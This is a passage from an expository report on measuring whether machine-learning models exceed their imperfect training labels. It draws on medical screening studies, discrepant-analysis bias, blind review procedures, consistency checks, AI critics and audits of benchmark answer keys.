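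Many of the graders' mistakes followed a pattern. Krause and colleagues compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists. Missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, caused 36% of the disagreements, and dust spots and lens flaws that looked like disease caused another 20%. The same flaw can appear in many photographs, so a model could learn to repeat the mistake.

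Krause and colleagues trained a model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades from ophthalmologists and from graders at EyePACS, a screening network. They used a separate set of 3,737 adjudicated photographs, equal to 0.22% of the training set, to choose the image resolution, the network design and when to stop training. They did not train the model's weights on adjudicated grades.

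The table shows how well three versions of the model detected moderate or worse disease, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen photograph with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it.

| Reference used for scoring | Original model | Original model with sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
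| Adjudicated grades | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The choice of reference mattered more for detecting mild disease. Sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades, but by only about one percentage point against the majority vote. A microaneurysm fills at most one pixel in the original 299-by-299 images and about seven in the sharper ones. The majority vote had missed many microaneurysms, so detecting them probably did little to improve the model's score against it. A developer who relied on the majority vote might have decided that sharper images were not worth using.

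Krause and colleagues conclude that the small adjudicated set allowed them to improve the model substantially. But the final model also had more training data and a newer network design, and they did not compare it with a model tuned on ordinary grades. The results therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from adjudication.

The final model was about as good as individual readers. Its kappa for agreement with the consensus on the five grades was 0.84, compared with 0.80 to 0.91 for the specialists and 0.80 to 0.84 for the ophthalmologists. Krause and colleagues had set it to miss as few cases as possible, so it found 97.1% of the moderate or worse cases but wrongly flagged 7.7% of the other photographs. The comparison favored the specialists, because they had helped to decide the consensus.

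It is less clear whether the model exceeded its training labels, because nobody adjudicated the training photographs. The majority vote of the three ophthalmologists had a kappa of 0.87, slightly above the model's. If the training labels were as good as that vote, the model did not exceed them on this measure.

### Second looks at a detector's false positives

Setio and colleagues organized LUNA16, a public competition for programs that find lung nodules. They counted a nodule as real if at least three of the four radiologists had marked it, which gave 1,186 nodules. Finding a nodule that only one or two radiologists had marked did not change a detector's score, and neither did finding a very small nodule or another abnormality the radiologists had marked. Detectors were penalized only for findings that no radiologist had marked.

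Competitors without their own data trained their systems on nine-tenths of the scans, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every scan. Setio and colleagues then averaged the outputs of several neural networks. They set this combined system to produce an average of one false positive per four scans, or 222 in total, and checked whether these were really false.

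Research staff first removed obvious mistakes, such as blood vessels and ribs, and detections close to something the radiologists had already marked, which left 127 detections. Four expert readers judged each one independently, but for some detections Setio and colleagues reused four radiologists' verdicts from an earlier study. At least three readers accepted 69 detections as nodules of 3 mm or more, and all four accepted 41. The original reference also required acceptance by at least three readers, so by its standard 31% of the 222 "false positives" were correct deviations.

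Most of the overlooked nodules were small or faint. Others were in scans with several nodules or were part of a larger abnormality. Many of these omissions were probably random lapses of attention, so a network would not necessarily learn to repeat them.

As in the studies of relabelled photographs, the expert readers may have been inclined to accept the system's suggestions, and this kind of discrepant analysis could only raise the system's score.

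The system also does not seem to have exceeded its labels overall, although it could correct some of the radiologists' omissions. With the 69 additions, the scans contain 1,255 known nodules, and the original reference includes 94.5% of them. At this threshold, the best combination of networks found 93.7% of the original 1,186, or about 1,111. Even if it also found all 69 additions, its total would be about 1,180, or 94.0%, and it would still have about 150 false positives.

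### Biopsies and verification bias

Breast screening programmes regularly take X-ray images, called mammograms, of women without symptoms. Women whose mammograms look suspicious return for further tests. These may include a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for a laboratory to examine. A biopsy is much better evidence of cancer than an opinion about an image, but women whose mammograms look normal don't usually have one.

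Verification bias arises when patients do not all get the same reference test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* distinguishes partial verification, in which some patients never have the reference test, from differential verification, in which some have a different one. For example, in a study of scans for blood clots in the lungs, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the reference test, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether clots appeared later.

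A simple example shows how this can put the wrong side ahead. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer. Radiologists recall seven of them for tests. A model flags six of those seven and two of the three whom the radiologists missed. The radiologists' true sensitivity is 70% and the model's is 80%. The outcome of the comparison depends on which cancers enter the records:

| Cancers in the records | Radiologists' measured sensitivity | Model's measured sensitivity |
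|---|---|---|
| Only those in recalled women | 7/7 = 100% | 6/7 = 86% |
| All ten, because the other three cause symptoms later | 7/10 = 70% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Nine, because one that only the model flagged never causes symptoms | 7/9 = 78% | 7/9 = 78% |

If the records include only women whom the radiologists recalled for more tests, they contain no cancers that the radiologists missed, and both of the extra cancers the model found count as false alarms. Longer follow-up corrects most of this, but it cannot reveal a cancer that never causes symptoms or that nobody looks for.

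The same bias affects published comparisons. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* applied a model to old mammograms, so women whom only the model flagged had received no further tests. The paper acknowledges that this may have favoured the radiologists. Another analysis in the paper counted cancers from the next screening round and later years, which partly corrects the problem.

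A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, calls verification bias the main limitation of the 13 studies it covers. It found that only seven looked up women with normal results in a cancer registry. Another review, *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, indicates how much the reference can change. Studies that counted only cancers found at screening had 6.4 to 7.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Studies that added cancers found in the following one or two years had 7.1 to 12.2, although the populations also differed.

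Some studies introduce bias when they select test cases. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* describes a test drawn from 1,225 women screened in Saudi Arabia. The researchers kept only 100 examinations that had led to a biopsy, 61 of which showed cancer. The biopsies provided a reliable answer for every case, but the test excluded any cancer that no doctor had suspected, so the model had no opportunity to find one.

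### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one that causes symptoms after a normal screening result and before the next screening. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, about 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers. The tumour may have grown after the mammogram, the radiologists may have missed it, or it may have been present but invisible on an X-ray.

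These cancers let researchers test a model on cases originally read as "normal". *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an older and a newer version of a commercial model on Norwegian mammograms. The model scores each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. The table shows how often each version gave the highest score to women who had cancer.

| | Older version | Newer version |
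|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

Both versions gave the highest score to almost half of the women whose cancers screening had missed, but the newer version was better only on cancers that radiologists had found. The model may have approached the limit of what a mammogram can show about interval cancers. The paper raises a similar possibility, because several different models have reached almost the same overall accuracy on Norwegian data.

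A high score does not mean the model would have caught the cancer. Women without cancer can also receive a 10, and a programme cannot recall everyone who does. The score may also come from a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues therefore had two radiologists check whether a model had marked the correct place on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers.

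Many interval cancers leave no sign that a person can see. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening mammograms of 119 women in Switzerland with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82 (69%).

For those 82 women, "no visible cancer" may have correctly described the image, even though cancer appeared later. If a model flags such a mammogram, it may have detected a sign of cancer too subtle for people to see, or it may have recognized a general risk factor, such as dense breast tissue, without detecting a tumour. The later diagnosis supports the model's warning in both cases, so we cannot tell them apart from follow-up alone.

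Researchers can learn more by letting the model's warnings lead to tests. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which a model read each mammogram alongside two radiologists. Radiologists met to decide jointly on examinations that the model scored above a set threshold, even if neither of the first two had flagged them. A warning from the model alone could therefore lead to a biopsy, although the radiologists at the meeting could still dismiss a correct warning.

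ScreenTrustMRI, a randomized trial, used a model to choose women for an additional MRI scan. MRI detects breast cancer more reliably than mammography, and its result does not depend on whether a radiologist saw anything on the mammogram. In an earlier Dutch trial, inviting women to have an MRI halved the rate of interval cancers. An MRI can therefore confirm some of the model's warnings without waiting for symptoms.

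### The MASAI trial

A randomized trial can avoid much of the verification problem because it compares groups of women, without having to settle each disputed mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms.

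In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the system to help detect cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the final group sizes as 53,043 women with AI and 52,872 without.

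| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel. The paper also reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The advantage in detection became clear only with the full data. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that after the first 80,033 women, the rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

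The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. It succeeded, since the rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) was below 1.20. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group did have fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or had reached a more advanced tumour stage (38 against 48), but the numbers are small.

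The higher sensitivity is only partly due to fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If AI had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women without preventing any interval cancers, the sensitivity would still have been 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and would have appeared even if all the extra cancers were harmless.

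Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary treatment. A biopsy cannot rule out overdiagnosis, because it shows whether cancer is present, not what would have happened without treatment. In MASAI, AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other extra cancers might have appeared at the next screening, later or never, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

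The expert panel argues against overdiagnosis as the explanation for the extra cancers because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more likely to become dangerous than those confined to the place where they began, but one would also expect a cancer that would have remained harmless to be small and not to have spread. The next screening round could provide better evidence. The AI group should have fewer new cancers than the other group if AI mainly found cancers earlier, and a similar number if it found harmless ones.

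Earlier detection also helps a patient only if earlier treatment works better. Randomized trials have shown that mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer, so a benefit from better screening is plausible. MASAI's main outcome was interval cancers, a less direct measure of benefit than deaths.

MASAI provides strong evidence that radiologists with AI can find more cancers than radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. It did not test the model alone, so it does not show that Transpara exceeds the readers. It also does not show whether Transpara exceeds the labels it trained on.

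### Heart tracings and later heart disease

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, takes more effort but measures how well the heart pumps. One such measure is the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pumps out with each beat.

Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, trained a neural network to predict the result of a patient's echocardiogram from their ECG. They used paired recordings from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients and labelled a heart as weak if its ejection fraction was 35% or less. The labels came from the echocardiogram, which is the better test, so the network did not have to learn from doctors' readings of the ECGs.

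On 52,870 other patients, the network had a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. Attia and colleagues then followed patients whose echocardiograms had not shown a weak heart. Those the network had flagged were about four times as likely to develop one later as those it had not (hazard ratio 4.1, 95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). In Medical Xpress' *Study uses AI to create inexpensive* (2019), Paul Friedman, one of the researchers, says the network presumably detected subtle changes that occur before the heart muscle weakens.

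The original labels were still correct. They recorded whether the heart was weak at the time, so a heart that weakened years later was labeled "no". The network's answers for those hearts were errors on the task it was trained for, but they contained information about whether a heart would weaken later. A developer who changed those labels to "yes" would change the task from detecting weakness to also predicting it.

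The 35% cut-off explains many of the other false positives, because a patient with an ejection fraction of 40% has a weakened heart but counts as negative. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that 59% of the network's false positives had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%. The review's other figures imply a share of about 44%, since 35% of flagged patients had the condition with the original cut-off and 63.4% had it with a cut-off of 50%. By either figure, a large share of these "errors" came from turning a continuous measurement into a yes-or-no label.

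Even with a fourfold risk, most of the patients the network wrongly flagged may not develop a weak heart. If 2% of the patients it cleared later developed one, roughly 8% of those it wrongly flagged would, and 92% would not. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* reports that when researchers tested the model on European patients, only 39.9% of those it flagged had a weak heart, and the model was only moderately successful at predicting future weakness in patients with normal hearts.

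The warnings may also reflect poor health in general. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a recent review, lists many ECG models for which patients with false-positive results later had worse outcomes. For example, patients with false-positive results from a model for abnormal potassium levels had higher risks of death and hospital admission. If false positives for very different conditions all predict poor outcomes, some of the models may simply be flagging patients who are older or sicker.

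Follow-up has gaps here too. A patient receives a later diagnosis only after another scan, and sicker patients probably have more scans. Successful treatment can also make a useful warning look false. A developer who wants to predict future disease can train directly on later outcomes. The review reports that models trained this way have been more accurate than those trained to diagnose current disease, but the outcome labels would have the same gaps.

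### Training on patients' pain

Developers can also replace the doctor's judgment with a different kind of label. Radiologists use X-rays to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a painful joint disease, from 0 to 4, but many patients with low grades have severe pain. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same X-ray grade. Slides published by the National Academies describe how Pierson, Cutler and colleagues examined whether the X-rays contained signs of pain that the grades leave out.

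The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray observations from 2,877 people. It learned mainly to predict each patient's own pain score for the knee, but also the radiologists' grade and other visible features. They then tested it on 1,295 other people.

The network's predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. Before adjustment, the average difference in pain between Black patients and others was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the difference by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

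The choice of label seems to have been essential. When the researchers trained the same type of network to predict the radiologists' grades, its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in those grades. Such a model would agree closely with its labels but would also miss whatever the grades leave out. According to the slides, hospitals have plenty of X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays paired with patients' accounts of their pain are much harder to find.

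When the training set included Black patients, the network reduced the racial difference in pain by an average of 4.9 times as much as the grades did, but by only 2.3 times as much when the researchers left those patients out.

The network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades did, but those grades describe damage to the joint, so the comparison does not show that the radiologists misread the X-rays. Nor did the network exceed its own labels, the patients' pain scores. It predicted them only weakly, and a patient's own report remains the better evidence of how much the knee hurts. The network's advantage over the grades came from training on an outcome closer to the researchers' question. *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) similarly used damage visible on MRI scans as the target for a model that reads X-rays.

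A model trained on such an outcome can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Researchers at Dartmouth Health used knee X-rays from the same source, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, to train networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks did better than chance, with an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, although a knee contains no plausible sign of either. They probably used indirect clues, such as differences between the places where patients had their X-rays taken.

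The pain study checked for this problem in several ways. The network's predictions were still related to pain after the study adjusted for race, income, education, body weight and the place where the X-ray was taken. The study also trained the network on data from four of the five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network accounted for 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and for 31% of the racial difference, compared with 7% for the grades. Site-specific clues therefore cannot explain the whole result, but the study could not determine which features of the knee the network was using.

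## How a grader can tell a correct deviation from an error

When there is no biopsy or later diagnosis to settle a disagreement, a grader has to judge a deviation using the same picture, question or program that the first labeller saw. If correct deviations are rare enough, even a careful grader will accept more errors than correct deviations.

### How often an accepted deviation is correct

Suppose a model produces 10,000 deviations, of which 2% are correct. A reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. That makes 180 of the 200 correct deviations and 980 of the 9,800 wrong ones, so the share of accepted deviations that are correct is:

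180 / (180 + 980) = 15.5%, or about 16%

If 2% of deviations are correct, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, acceptance multiplies the odds that a deviation is correct by 9, from 2:98 to 18:98. About 16% of accepted deviations are then correct. To raise that share to half, the reviewer would have to multiply the odds by 49, for example by accepting 98% of correct deviations and 2% of wrong ones. Requiring a second, equally accurate reviewer to agree would multiply the odds by 9 again and raise the share to 62%, but only if the two reviewers make independent mistakes.

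The share of deviations that are correct before review matters as much as the reviewer's skill. Penquitt and colleagues examined confident COCO detections that matched no label, and about 38% pointed to label errors. The same reviewer would be right in 85% of acceptances at that share. The share also rises as a model improves. Suppose 2% of the labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong, and the model's mistakes are independent of the label errors. If the model is 70% accurate, 4.5% of its deviations are correct, and the reviewer is right in 30% of acceptances. If the model is 98% accurate, those figures rise to 50% and 90%.

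A grader's error rates can also vary with the strength of the model it grades and the difficulty of the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model grading without a reference rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Developers who test a grader on easy problems will therefore overestimate how well it recognizes correct deviations on hard ones.

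### Reviewing only the disagreements

To save work, a developer might review only the cases where the model and the label disagree, correct the wrong labels, and score the model again. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, report that laboratories had used it since at least 1984. They credit the first criticism to Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*. Hadgu warned that the method overstates a new test's accuracy even when a perfect test settles the disagreements. Miller and others then demonstrated this bias algebraically.

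The table shows how it arises in 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A perfect reviewer examines the 80 disagreements and corrects the 40 wrong labels among them.

| | Cases | Model matches original label | Model matches repaired label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 860 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the model right | 40 | No | Yes |
| Only the label right | 40 | No | No |
| Both wrong | 60 | Yes | Yes |

The model is right in 900 cases, so its true accuracy is 90%. It scores 92% against the original labels and 96% against the repaired ones. The repair raised the accuracy of the labels from 90% to 94% but made them worse for measuring this model, because the model shares all 60 of the remaining label errors.

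The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked expert panels in 1998 how studies of diagnostic tests should handle disagreements, and its later guidance rejects discrepant analysis. Because this method reviews only the disagreements, it can turn them into agreements but not the reverse, so it can never lower the score. The FDA points out that even settling each disagreement by coin toss would raise the score. In the example above, coin tosses would on average settle 40 of the 80 disagreements in the model's favor, and the model would again score 96%.

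Alonzo and Pepe illustrate the bias with 324 specimens that other researchers had tested for chlamydia, a bacterial infection. A newer test called EIA found 20 of the 23 infections identified by cell culture, the usual reference, for a sensitivity of 87.0%. When a third test, PCR, settled the ten disagreements between EIA and culture, EIA's sensitivity rose to 92.3% (24 of 26).

Alonzo and Pepe's alternative is a composite reference, which counts a specimen as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, whatever the new test shows. This requires also running PCR on the 294 specimens that were negative on both culture and EIA, where it found two more infections. Including these and one infection that culture had found but PCR had not, EIA's sensitivity was 82.8% (24 of 29). If PCR had found nine infections among the 294 instead of two, the sensitivity would have been 66.7%. Because culture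 and EIA agree on so many specimens, even a small error rate among those agreements can greatly change the sensitivity estimate.

The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis, but some still use it. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes retesting 62 disagreements, after which the panel's agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%". By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes investigating the disagreements but leaves the performance figures unchanged.

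### What the disagreements can measure

Reviewing the disagreements is still a fair way to find out whether a model exceeds its labels. Cases in which both are right, or both are wrong, add equally to the accuracy of each, so they cancel out of the difference:

model's accuracy − labels' accuracy = (only the model right − only the label right) / all cases

In the example, the difference in accuracy is (40 − 40)/1,000 = 0, which is correct because the model and the label are both 90% accurate. If the reviewer had sided with the model 50 times and with the label 30 times, the model would be 2 percentage points more accurate, regardless of how many of the other 920 cases were wrong. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

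Disagreements alone can't establish how many times more errors one side makes than the other, because both can be wrong where they agree. In an example from the FDA's guidance, a new test and an imperfect reference disagree on 9 of 220 patients, and the new test is wrong about 1 of them and the reference about 8. Both are also wrong about another 7 patients, so the new test makes 8 errors in total and the reference makes 15. Discrepant analysis would miss the 7 shared errors and give 99.5% agreement for the new test, although its true accuracy is 96.4%.

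The comparison also depends on the reviewer not favouring one side. A reviewer who makes random mistakes in 20% of cases would, on average, turn a true split of 50 to 30 into 46 to 34, which shrinks the difference but does not reverse it. A reviewer who favours the model can create a difference where none exists. If the true split is 40 to 40, a reviewer who accepts all of the model's correct answers and a fifth of its wrong ones would report 48 to 32.

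### Blind review with a sample of the agreements

These calculations suggest the following procedure for measuring both the model and its labels:

1. Decide in advance what evidence will settle a case and who will judge it, without using the model's answers to choose.
2. Collect the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.
3. Show reviewers two answers in random order, without saying which came from the model. For an agreement, pair the shared answer with a plausible alternative, so that reviewers cannot recognize the disputed cases.
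4. Allow "neither" and "can't tell" as answers. Report the result twice, with the undecided cases counted first for the model and then against it.
5. Use the error rate in the sampled agreements to estimate the number of errors in all of them.

Blinding reviewers to the source of each answer matters because annotators tend to accept suggestions, as seen with suggested classes in the COCO relabelling. Blinding can fail if the model's answers have a recognizable style, such as unusually smooth outlines. Developers can reduce this problem by asking reviewers to answer the question themselves before seeing either answer, although this takes longer.

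The fifth step needs only a short calculation. Suppose reviewers examine all 80 disagreements in the earlier example and 200 of the 920 agreements, and find that 13 of those 200 are wrong. The estimated accuracy of the model is then:

40/1,000 + 920/1,000 × 187/200 = 90%

The first term counts the disagreements that reviewers decided in the model's favor, and the second estimates how many of the agreements are correct. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 280 reviews instead of 1,000. If reviewers had found no errors in the 200 agreements they checked, up to about 1.5% of all the agreements could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

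*Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) derives the estimates and margins of error for this kind of sampling. In its invented example, a new test and an imperfect reference classify 3,000 specimens, and an exact but expensive test then checks 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results. The new test's sensitivity is 90% measured against the reference, but the estimate from the exact test is 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. This takes 800 exact tests, while a simple random sample would need 1,450 for the same precision.

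The FDA insists that only a true reference standard should settle the disagreements, because otherwise the results may be of little or no use. Many machine learning tasks have no such standard. A panel can still show whether the model or the labels are better if it makes fewer mistakes than both and its mistakes don't favour either. Alonzo and Pepe note a particular danger when the resolving test makes errors like those of the new test. A model from the same family as the one under review would therefore be a poor judge.

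### Certifying a model from agreement between annotators

When reviewers cannot settle the disputed cases but several annotators have labelled every example, Xu and colleagues show that agreement among the annotators can sometimes establish that a model is more accurate than the average annotator. Their method compares an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy with a lower limit on the model's.

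Two annotators agree whenever both are right, which sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. If one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. The average accuracy is therefore at most the square root of the average agreement, where the average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves.

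For example, five annotators form 25 ordered pairs. Five of these pair an annotator with themselves, and the other 20 agree on 80% of examples. The upper limit is:

√((5 × 1 + 20 × 0.8) / 25) = √0.84 = 91.7%

The model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the annotators' pooled label, such as their majority vote. This holds if, when the pooled label is wrong, the model gives the true answer more often than any particular wrong one. A model that agrees with the pooled label more than 91.7% of the time is then more accurate than the average annotator.

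The test set must also be large enough. By Xu and colleagues' formula, a model that agrees with the pooled label on 95% of 10,000 examples passes with more than 99.9% confidence. With 1,000 examples and otherwise the same figures, the confidence is less than 30%.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to SNLI, a set of 10,000 test questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by five annotators. The model SemBERT matched 91.9% of the pooled labels, and the reported confidence that it beat the average annotator was 99.99%. That confidence is based on an approximate upper limit of 87.9%, which leaves out each annotator's agreement with themselves and is reliable only if the annotators are about equally accurate. With the strict limit of 90.4%, the same formula gives a confidence of roughly 70%. On a harder task, sorting film reviews into five levels of sentiment, the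 best model matched 59.1% of the pooled labels, below even the approximate limit of 66.0%.

A model can pass this test without exceeding the pooled labels. If annotators make independent mistakes on yes-or-no questions, 80% agreement implies that each is about 89% accurate, and a majority vote of five would be right 98.8% of the time. A model could therefore be much more accurate than the average annotator and still be less accurate than the labels it trained on.

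Shared errors can make the certificate false. Suppose three of five annotators have the same misconception about 20% of yes-or-no questions, and nobody makes any other mistake. The majority vote is then wrong on those questions, so a model that copies it is 80% accurate. The average annotator is 88% accurate, because two of the five are always right. Pairs of annotators agree on 88% of questions on average, which gives an upper limit of 95.1%. Because the model matches the pooled labels 100% of the time, the method would certify it as better than the average annotator, although it is 8 points worse.

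Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers to check the assumptions. They did this in two artificial tasks, where people named the most common colour or shape in a picture. Both assumptions held there, but such pictures are unlikely to produce the kind of misconception that makes the method fail.

### Contradictions between answers

Contradictions can reveal some mistakes when no reliable label exists. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for groups of related questions whose true answers must obey a known rule. For instance, a team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup. If a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which.

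Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns should not change the rating when castling is impossible. But in a test of 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a real game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then lowered it to 0% after the move it had recommended.

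Searching eight times as many positions reduced the program's failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more of them than random sampling did. A program that rarely fails on ordinary examples may therefore still make mistakes that a more targeted search would find.

Consistency checks are better at rejecting answers than at confirming them. Suppose a check catches 30% of wrong deviations and never rejects a correct one. If 2% of all deviations are correct, only 2.8% of those that pass are correct. Several checks that catch different mistakes would do better, but a systematic error can pass all of them. For example, a model that calls every wolf in snow a dog will probably give the same answer when the picture is reflected.

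A grader can apply the same checks to the reference labels. If an answer key gives different answers to two versions of the same question, at least one entry is wrong, and a reviewer can examine both before using either to penalize a model.

### Models that look for flaws

A reviewer may not notice a mistake until someone points it out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on specific faults in a program. A reviewer can then check a particular line instead of judging the whole answer.

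To get programs with known faults for training and testing the critic, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. Contractors then compared several critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. The description of the inserted bug helped them identify the critiques that mentioned it.

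CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, although the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The inserted bugs were generally more serious and harder for people to find than natural ones, so success on them may not reflect performance on ordinary errors.

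The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless". Most of these examples did not involve code, although the critics had trained on code. In discrepant analysis, these would be agreements in which both sides were wrong, so a review of only the disagreements would have missed them. A developer could use critics to help choose which agreements to examine, and also check a random sample to estimate how many are wrong.

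Critics also report faults that do not exist, and longer critiques contain more of these false reports. If 5% of approved answers are flawed, and a critic objects to 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones, only 17% of its objections are justified. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own.

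Developers can also use inserted errors to test the reviewers. They can replace some correct labels with plausible wrong ones, mix these cases into the review, and measure how often reviewers recognize that the model is right. They can also pair correct labels with wrong model answers and measure how often reviewers accept the error. These two rates correspond to the 90% and 10% in the first example, and without this test developers have to guess them.

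In debate, a related method, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. McAleese and colleagues note that earlier experiments showed some potential for helping people judge answers more accurately. But most of them used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The debaters' advantage over the judges was access to the text, so the results are weak evidence that a judge could follow a dispute that requires more skill than the judge has.

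### Audits of answer keys for language models

Audits of language-model benchmarks have found both kinds of grading error. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 answers that mathematics checkers had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. Most of the wrongful rejections came from differences in language, format or notation.

The references contain errors too. The same survey gives error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, which record whether each step in a mathematical argument is right.

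SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real software. OpenAI's audit found many tests that reject working solutions, but the tests also accept some incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that tried to get known incorrect fixes past the tests and succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. These percentages are the share of tasks on which a wrong fix can pass. The share of accepted fixes that are wrong depends on how often models produce such fixes.

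The two audits cover different parts of the problem. OpenAI's auditors mostly examined tasks that models failed, which can reveal correct answers that were marked wrong but can't show where tests accept wrong answers. A developer who corrected only the tests these auditors criticized would raise models' scores without fixing the tests that are too lenient, much as discrepant analysis does.

Corrections can also be wrong. The original tests for MBPP, another set of programming problems, accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that an extended set of tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were faulty. In the study of SWE-bench Verified, language models wrote new tests to close the loopholes, but 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Checking new tests against solutions believed to be correct catches such defects, provided the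 solutions are in fact correct.

### When agreement between strong models is evidence

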